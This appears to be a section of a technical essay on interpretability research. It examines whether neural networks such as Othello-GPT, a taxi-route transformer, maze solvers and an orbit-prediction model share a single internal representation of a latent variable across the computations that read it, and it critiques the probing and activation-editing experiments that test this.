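If the data are the four corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the lowest sum is −2. The mixed neuron then needs b = 2, and since 4 is more than 2, separate neurons are better. If the data are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the lowest sum is −1, so b = 1 and mixing is better. The variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, but their extreme values occur together only in the first. If all the extreme combinations occur, the best solution always keeps the variables separate.

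Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, where removing extreme combinations from the data mixed the variables much more than removing central ones. Their theory explains when a representation is factored, but not how many copies of each variable a network holds. The theory also suggests why the trained apple network mixed the stem with the body. Its training data contained a single apple whose size and stem never varied, so nothing in the data showed that the two could vary separately. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, saw and chose among many variants of each picture.

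## Othello: one board square and the moves that depend on it

Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, receives only a list of the squares played so far. It therefore has to compute the position of the discs, whereas the networks that draw skulls receive everything they need in their input. Each disc affects the legality of many moves, so a single square is a good place to look for a shared representation.

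### How one disc affects many moves

Black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. D4 and the other three central squares each share a row, column or diagonal with 27 other squares, and even a corner square shares one with 21.

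In the games that Othello-GPT learned from, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens at C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and three legal moves. If we change D5 back to white and leave every other disc alone, white has five:

| White's move | With D5 black | With D5 white | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | legal | illegal | D5 was the disc it trapped |
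| B5 | illegal | legal | traps C5 against D5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal | traps D4 against D5 |
| F5 | illegal | legal | traps E5 against D5 |
| C4 | legal | legal | traps D4 against E4 |
| E6 | legal | legal | traps E5 against E4 |

All six moves lie on lines through D5, but the change affects them differently, so a network that raised or lowered the scores of all moves near D5 would get some of them wrong. A network also couldn't have memorised the right answer, because black's first move always leaves white with a single disc, so no legal game reaches the changed position.

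### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position, and one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. Each token shows which square was played but not who played it, and nothing in the input describes the board or the rules.

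After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data with no games that open at C5, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorized games.

The training moves were random, so every legal move was equally likely to come next. The best possible prediction therefore gives all legal moves the same probability and all other moves zero. In effect, each run of the network classifies 60 possible moves on one board as legal or illegal.

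Li and colleagues trained a second network on games between expert players, who choose moves for strategic reasons, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues in which this kind of network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Something other than the board must have influenced those predictions. The experiments below use networks trained on random games.

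### "Mine" and "yours"

To look for the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

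The choice of labels matters because of how colour, turn and ownership are related. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and let o be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". If c is 1 for black and −1 for white, then

c = t × o

Suppose the network stores t and o along separate directions. A linear probe can read o directly, but it can't recover c, because it can add its inputs but not multiply them. c is of little use to the network, since the rule of capture is the same for both players.

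Telling whether a square is empty is much simpler, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared. Attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions, and Nanda and colleagues could tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after those heads. Occupancy wouldn't count as *learned* under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, since a linear function of the input gives the same answer, but ownership would, because it depends on the whole history of captures.

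### Editing a disc

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board. They picked a disc and used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They let the network compute its next layer, adjusted the activation again, and repeated this through the last layer. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer.

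Both teams worked out which N moves would be legal on the edited board and compared them with the network's N highest-scoring moves. They counted every illegal move in the network's list and every legal move missing from it:

| Experiment | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
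| Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The two lists are the same length, so each illegal move in the network's list displaces a legal one and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the edits left any errors. For the unreachable positions, the figure is at most 3%.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu) also found a linear representation of the discs that causally affects the network's moves. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg report almost no errors even when they change several discs at once. However, they tried many combinations of edit strengths for each test position, so their result may overstate how well an edit with fixed strengths would work.

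These are common edits, as defined earlier. All the move scores come from the same run, so the same change applies to every question. The right response also differs from move to move, as with the six moves around D5.

But as the two-copy toy model showed, common edits can't rule out copies. The network might have one copy of D5 for moves along the row and another for moves along the column, and these edits could change both. To detect copies, a researcher could look for an edit that makes B5 legal but leaves D3 illegal, even though both moves depend on the same fact about D5. None of these studies reports such a search.

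### Why one layer isn't enough

In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but by the next layer the probe's output had returned to the original colour. The edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit enough layers to change the predictions.

They suggest that the network may still use information from earlier layers, or that it may repair itself as in the hydra effect. The edits change only the activation at the latest move, so attention heads in later layers can still get the old information from the activations at all the earlier moves, which imply the original board.

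So the network computes a disc's owner and then updates the result in later layers, which is still compatible with a shared representation. If several layers add to the same direction in the residual stream, a later reader receives their sum as a single record. Nanda and colleagues found that probes from different layers point in similar directions, which is consistent with this account. But a reader in the sixth layer may depend on an earlier version of the record than a reader in the eighth. Editing every layer changes all the versions together, so it can't show whether any single version serves all the readers.

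Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked more directly for a second copy of a square's representation. They removed the directions that the square's probe used at one layer and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique.

The test is weaker than it sounds because it can miss copies. In the two-copy toy model, removing the direction midway between the copies leaves nothing for a new probe to find. The test also doesn't look for copies in other layers. The 33% figure is strange too, because Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% just by guessing the most likely state of each square at each turn. Unless Singh and colleagues weighted the three states equally, their second probe failed to learn even how common each state is.

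### Local rules that write the board

A program would find the owner of D5 by replaying the game move by move. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, so it must work out many captures in parallel.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that OthelloGPT uses a bag of heuristics. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* sets out the rule about discs landing on A4 that Mitchell describes. Singh and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues traced this rule to a single neuron in the second layer. The case study offers the natural hypothesis that many similar rules together produce the model's representation of the board.

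Later work gives some reason to doubt that local rules are a complete explanation. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by Jim Maar, who found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next across the whole board. Nanda and colleagues had already found a separate linear signal for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this signal for one flipped disc reduced the average errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc hadn't flipped. So the signal affects the predicted moves, but the experiment doesn't show whether the move computations read it directly or only through the board representation.

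It's also hard to tell a bag of heuristics from a general rule when a transformer computes the rule in parallel. Counting one to six trapped discs in each direction, 15 to 18 lines could make a move on a given square legal, for a total of 960 across all 60 squares. Since the network can't loop over the board, even a perfect implementation of the rule might need a separate check for each line. Finding many local checks is therefore weak evidence against a systematic method. The network's errors would be more informative, because heuristics should fail in unusual positions that a complete set of checks would handle.

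### Local patterns that read it

The 960 lines matter even more for the computations that turn the board into moves. With white to move and D5 white, a neuron could detect that B5 is legal by computing

max(0, [B5 empty] + [C5 yours] + [D5 mine] − 2)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 if all three are true and 0 in every other case. Similar neurons could detect the lines that make D3 and F5 legal. Each would be a very local pattern, but all three would take "D5 mine" as an input. If they read it from the same direction in the residual stream, they would share a representation of D5, however D5 came to be written there.

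So a network could use local rules to write the board and to read it, and still be more than a bag of heuristics, because all the rules would use the same board.

Singh and colleagues found many neurons that behave like these detectors. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the true state of the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether C5 is "yours", with a prediction at the end of each branch. The branches that end in a prediction of high activity describe when the neuron responds.

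In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The other neurons may do something less rule-like, but some could be detectors for longer lines. Each tree was limited to four checks in a row, too few for a line with four trapped discs, which has six squares to check.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, or fixed them at their average activity, performance fell sharply, most of all for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

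A finer test compared two lines that could each make the same move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Singh and colleagues removed only the neurons whose trees matched one line. They measured the effect in positions where that line alone made the move legal, and in control positions where only the other line did. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the results were:

| How far the move's probability fell | Matching line | Other line |
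|---|---|---|
| To below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| To below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% |

Removing the neurons for one line therefore often leaves the other line working, so by the mechanical standard, the network has distinct computations even for a single move. But in about two thirds of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the matching neurons were removed. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that there are other mechanisms they haven't found.

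### What nobody has traced

No study described here has traced all the readers of one square. Changing a disc in the residual stream correctly changes the set of predicted moves, and the removal experiments show that pattern neurons help produce those moves. The studies have yet to show that the pattern neurons get their information about a disc from the direction that the edits change.

Singh and colleagues found indirect evidence for this step. Many neurons' input weights line up with the probe directions for particular squares, and the decision trees tended to pick out the same squares. Trees trained on the probe readings instead of the true board worked about as well. But neither result shows how a neuron responds when only the disc information it receives changes. Path patching could test this for D5 by changing that information for one candidate neuron at a time.

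To make their "latent saliency maps", Li and colleagues took one predicted move, edited each square in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. Editing one square and recording the change in every move's probability would show which moves depend on that square, though a single neuron could be responsible for the changes in several moves.

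Late in the game, the network may also find legal moves through a shortcut that bypasses its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This remained true when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. Most empty squares are legal moves by this stage, so the shortcut could be based on which squares are empty. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average. Perhaps the shortcut produces an initial set of moves, which later layers correct using the board.

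### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the models' final hidden layers and found that the representations matched closely, which they regard as much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

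That seems too generous. The final hidden layer comes just before the output, so models that predict the same moves could have similar activations there even if they reached their predictions differently. The study shows that more language model architectures can learn to make legal Othello moves. But it doesn't edit the models' internal representation of the board or trace which later computations use it, so it adds little evidence that predictions of different moves share that representation.

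All the readers discussed so far use a disc for one purpose, to decide which moves are legal. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear. When they used probes fitted on the ordinary game to edit boards in the variant, the edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probes. The network therefore appears to use much the same representation for two quite different rules of legality.

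The two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, though, and an edit can also transfer if the copies only partly overlap. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, so they did not determine the effects of single layers or whether later layers compensate.

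## A street map in a model trained on taxi routes

The Othello-GPT experiments mostly test how a disc affects which moves are legal. A taxi's location has more varied consequences, so the taxi network is a better place to look for one representation with several kinds of reader.

### The original tests

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from New York taxi records. The records give only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers generated the routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. In all three models, nearly every top-ranked turn was legal, and a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection.

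Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. They describe a game in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't yet full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. They therefore designed tests that look further ahead:

- *Compression* takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route and check whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the other.
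- *Distinction* takes routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.
- The *detour test* replaces some of the model's chosen turns with other legal turns and checks whether it still completes a valid route.

| Training routes | Location recovered by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
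|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

They also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they corrupted real routes at the same error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models' world models were incoherent.

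That control relabels turns at random, so it covers only one kind of error. A network that had an accurate map but tracked the taxi's position incorrectly would make different errors, such as turns that are legal at some other intersection.

### An accurate map and an unreliable location

Beckmann and colleagues looked for this second kind of error in the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits, then subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction u. On new rides, the intersection whose average was closest to the layer 18 activations was the taxi's true location 99.7% of the time.

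The network does worse on rides unlike those in its training data. The routes used to reconstruct the map had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of this test, states with at least 60 moves completed and 20 remaining made up 5.4% of all states but produced 57.4% of the illegal turns. In such states, the network has a weaker signal along the direction that represents the true intersection. Because the directions for different intersections overlap, noise can make the signal for a wrong intersection the strongest. When the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in states where the network had been correct, it began to make illegal turns.

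They also reinterpret the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes, both activations matched the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. At that distance a typical continuation has 85 moves, so 30 continuations give the network about 2,500 chances to fail. A low score therefore reflects how well the network stays on course more than whether it represents two routes as reaching the same place.

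### The teleportation edit

To find out whether the network uses its record of the location, Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi by editing an activation:

1. Choose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from D but need different moves to reach it.
2. Give the network a ride whose first move takes the taxi to X.
3. At that move's token, edit the residual stream once, at layer 11:

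   h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

4. Run the remaining layers and take the highest-scoring token among the eight compass moves and the token that ends the ride.
5. Count a success if this move legally leads from T to D.

The edit succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes. The rate was 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, so 93.0% is probably a little high. On a larger set of scenes, average success rates ranged from 82 to 87% across this network and two smaller ones trained on random walks.

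An intersection on this map has just over two exits on average. If the edit had changed only which moves were legal, the network would often still have taken the wrong exit. So some later computation probably combines the edited location with the destination. But the test checks only one move, always next to the destination, and does not identify which computation reads the location. The edit is also made along a difference of means, which can change several copies of the location at once.

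### Evidence for each possible reader

Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's output matrix directly to each intersection's average activation at layer 31, which recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. This doesn't show that anything reads the location, because earlier layers may already have added the legal moves to the activation. Editing the activations gives better evidence. In 400 states late in rides, the researchers added the direction of a wrong intersection at layers 10 to 16. At the highest strength, the network's top move became illegal at the true location in 48% of cases, and in all of those cases it was legal at the added intersection. Random directions had this effect in 12% of cases.

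In the *street steering test*, the researchers replaced the activations before a move with averages, added an intersection's direction, and then gave the network the move. They checked which intersection's direction grew most at the move's token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The added direction was the only information about which intersection the taxi had left, so the network must use that direction to compute the next intersection.

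In the *street probing test*, linear probes predicted where each legal move would lead and were right in 89.2% of cases at intersections held out from training. This shows only that the information is available. The probes might also get some answers right by shifting the taxi's coordinates one block in the chosen direction.

The probing and steering tests can disagree. During the training of one of the smaller networks, the probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6% while the top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the steering test became less natural for the network, because the test supplies only one earlier location and the network normally uses several. They therefore treat success on the steering test as sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a network encodes the streets.

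**Later position estimates.** On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers removed the location from what the latest token could read at earlier moves. Their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. It recovered to 60.0% when they kept the location at the most recent earlier move, and to 91.7% when they kept it at the last six. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. The network therefore holds an estimate of the taxi's location at each move, and normally uses several earlier estimates together to produce the latest one. This is the clearest evidence for any of the readers because the edit, much like path patching, changed only what the latest token received from earlier ones.

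The network has a *goal compass*, a plane in its activation space where the angle encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves differed from that direction by a median of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. So the network uses the compass to choose among legal moves, and a separate mechanism to determine which moves are legal.

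No experiment in the paper or its appendix tests whether the network computes the compass from the intersection representation. To find the compass, the researchers first subtracted each intersection's average activation. This separates the compass from the location but doesn't show whether the network uses one to compute the other. The order of the layers would allow the network to compute the compass from the location, since the teleportation edit works best at layer 11 and the compass is most accurate at layer 16. The teleportation test doesn't show whether it does, because the test's destinations are all one move away and the researchers fitted the compass only on states at least three moves away.

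They could test this by changing the taxi's represented location at layer 11 and reading the compass at layer 16. They would need to remove any compass signal from the edit. For example, most destinations lie south of an intersection at Manhattan's northern tip, so the average activation for that intersection probably already contains a southward signal.

**The decision to stop.** At layer 20, another direction shows whether the taxi has arrived. Beckmann and colleagues took 1,500 states from rides and set the destination either to the current intersection or to one at least 15 moves away. The direction separated the two with 100% accuracy on new cases. Adding it made stopping the network's top choice in 98.3% of states far from the destination. But arrival depends on both the destination and the taxi's location, and the experiment varied only the destination. It remains to be tested whether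 the network ends the ride when a teleportation edit moves the taxi onto its destination.

### One correction and three tests

If several behaviours depend on the same record, correcting it should improve them all. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move and repeated the tests:

| Test | Without correction | With correction | Failures removed |
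|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

This is good evidence that all three tests depend on the taxi's location. It is weaker evidence that the location has many readers, because one illegal move can cause a failure in any of the tests. In a larger run of the uncorrected detour test, 25.6% of rides failed through an illegal move and 10.7% by stopping in the wrong place. A correction that helped only the computation of legal moves could therefore have improved all three results. To separate the readers, the researchers would need to report how the correction affects wrong stops and errors in the compass.

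The correction also left most detour and compression failures unfixed. Either it was too weak or poorly placed, or these failures have another cause besides a weak record of the location.

### Evidence against a single shared location

The models trained on shortest routes seem to have a compass without a good record of the intersection. Steering their compasses worked almost as well as in the random-walk model, with errors of 23 to 26 degrees. Yet when Beckmann and colleagues matched activations to intersection averages, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one of these models and 17.1% in the other. (They counted an intersection as reliable if at least 90% of its states matched correctly.)

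This is weaker evidence against sharing than it appears. In a separate experiment on the model trained on exact shortest routes, a linear probe identified the intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. So the location is present in that model, although the probe's directions worked less well than the averages for teleportation. A compass also needs only a rough location. If the destination is ten blocks away, placing the taxi two blocks from its true position changes the direction by at most about 12 degrees. The compass might therefore use a less precise version of the same record.

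The compass might also read coordinates. A linear map predicts the latitude and longitude of new intersections almost perfectly from their directions at layer 6 (R² = 0.988). Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses this information. If the compass reads coordinates while the computation of legal moves reads the intersection's identity, the two use different parts of the activation. Whether those parts count as one representation depends on whether a researcher can change one without changing the other.

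The order of learning also suggests that some uses can work without others. After 1,500 training steps, a smaller random-walk model got the complete set of legal moves right for 87% of intersections, and its compass error had fallen to 24.6 degrees. But the researchers could reliably identify only 8.8% of intersections. At least early in training, both abilities can evidently work from something less specific than the exact intersection.

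### Intersections grouped by legal moves

At that stage, the network may use the type of intersection to determine which moves are legal. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, and the network represents intersections with the same set by similar directions. For 91.4% of intersections, the direction is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*, since an affordance is an action that a situation allows.

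Packing limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections. In the mild cases, the directions for the wrong and right intersections were close (a median cosine of 0.65), and the two intersections typically had the same legal moves. The next move was therefore still legal, and the network could recover the right location from its earlier estimates. In one class of serious error, the median cosine was 0.38, and the intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

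But packing makes sharing harder to test. The computation of legal moves might read only the type of intersection, while other computations read the particular place. Moving the taxi to an intersection of a different type changes both, so all the answers could change correctly even if the computations share no variable. Packing can also hide shared mistakes. If the network confuses two intersections of the same type, it will get the next intersection wrong but the legal moves right, even if both computations read the same record.

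Researchers could avoid both problems by moving the taxi between intersections of the same type. The legal moves should stay the same, while the next intersection and the direction to the destination should change.

There is reason to expect networks to represent more than an intersection's type. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict random walks on a grid, where the next step depends on less than the walker's full position and the time. The networks still represented both in full, and their MLPs converted these representations into a prediction of the next step. The street steering test on the taxi network also requires more than the type, because intersections of the same type lead to different places.

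### Training that favours a single record

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it gather the information it needs into one current state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) encourage this by training a small second network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both networks succeed perfectly, each activation contains all the information from earlier tokens that is relevant to predicting later ones.

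*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens ahead improves compression on the same taxi data. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models of the same size and training length, the one trained this way scored 94.8% on the street probing test, compared with 81.9% for the other. It also lost the taxi's location on 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56%, but its compression score was only slightly higher, at 0.556 compared with 0.523. Since compression scores depend heavily on staying on course, neither improvement in compression shows that more computations share one record of the location.

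### Networks that solve mazes

Maze-solving networks provide a simpler test of whether a transformer uses a map. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read a list of the connections between a maze's cells and write out the path from start to finish. In one model, a sparse autoencoder found a single feature for each connection. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the model route its path through it, and switching off the feature for an existing connection could make the model avoid it, though adding worked better than removing. A second model used a connection-specific feature together with a general one, and adding connections worked in only 35% of cases. These edits show that the path depends on the internal map. But the input lists every connection, so the connections aren't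 latent variables, and the path is the only answer the researchers tested. They also edited the feature at every separator in the list, so the experiments can't show whether the model reads a connection from one place or from several.

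## Planetary orbits: whether a new question can use what was learned

The readers in the Othello, taxi and maze networks developed during training, alongside the representations they read. Stich's account of belief suggests a harder test, because a belief can also help to answer new questions. The test is to train a network on one task, give it a few examples of another task that depends on the same latent variable, and check whether its computation for the second task uses what it learned from the first.

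### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of this kind. When a network has only a few examples to learn from, many rules fit them equally well. The network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules and not others. A network with a usable record of the Othello board should favour rules that depend on the board. The *inductive bias probe* checks this in four steps:

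1. Choose a candidate state. A function φ maps each input x to its state φ(x), for example a list of Othello moves to the resulting board.
2. Make up a question about the state. In the simplest version, give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 labelled inputs. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new question, and record its answers for other inputs.
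4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

If m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that always gives the same answer gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

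Researchers can run this test without first finding the representation or deciding whether to label discs by colour or by owner, as they must with an ordinary probe. But the test can't show where a representation is, and fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may damage a representation that the original network had.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week in half of them and every six months in the rest. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still about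 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then asked it about force, which follows from the state:

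F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between the two bodies. After fine-tuning on 1% of the force vectors in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

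| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. A simple comparison method, which received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples, led to Newton's law in all five samples.

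Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples come from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. Symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any data, so five unrelated formulas mainly show that none of them describes this function well. The network clearly failed to learn Newton's law, but the formulas are poor evidence that it learned several separate laws instead.

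The comparison also puts the network at a disadvantage, because only the simple method received the masses, which the force depends on. A planet's positions reveal its acceleration but hardly anything about its mass. The planets weigh at most a 500th as much as their suns, so a planet ten times heavier would follow almost the same path.

Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. They rescaled the force vectors within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, and in the larger experiment they included two labelled points from every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the ratio of their masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, though the force now weakened with distance.

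### Different states with the same next moves

The simplest domain they tested is a line with up to five positions. The input is a list of steps to the left, steps to the right and pauses, and the state is the current position. Every network they trained on the five-position line predicted only legal steps, and their Othello networks predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. The probe gave much less impressive results:

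| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM trained to predict moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that passes a single running state from one step to the next. On the line, training to predict moves made the transformer more consistent within a state. In Othello, this training made the transformer no more consistent, and worse at telling boards apart.

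Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states that allow the same next moves. A strip of five squares, with black to move, shows what this would mean for a new reader:

| Board | A | B | C | D | E | Legal moves | More discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | white | black | black | empty | A | black |
| 2 | empty | white | white | black | empty | A | white |

A reader that receives only the list of legal moves can tell that black can play only at A. It can't tell who has more discs, or whether the move will flip one disc or two, because it must give the same answer for both boards. A reader with access to the owner of C could answer all these questions.

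The results partly fit this explanation. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones, and all five kinds of network showed a gap in the same direction. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves. But a network that used only the legal moves would have a D-IB of zero for boards that share them, so the Othello transformer must use something else as well.

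The network may still have a record of the board. To compute that A is legal, it needs information about what is on C, since the move would be illegal if C were empty. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board show that a network trained in much the same way uses such a record. The network tested here could hold the full board in its middle layers and mostly the legal moves in its last layer, where a new output would normally be attached. Affordance packing, found in the taxi network, could have a similar effect, because a new reader may need more than 100 examples to separate states whose directions are close together.

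Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues points the same way. They trained networks to answer three new questions about the Othello board, with and without earlier training on moves:

| New question | Transformer without earlier training | Transformer trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
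| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves helped all five kinds of network with all three new questions about the board. Some of the improvement could come from general skills, such as keeping track of whose turn it is, but the first question can't be answered from the legal moves alone.

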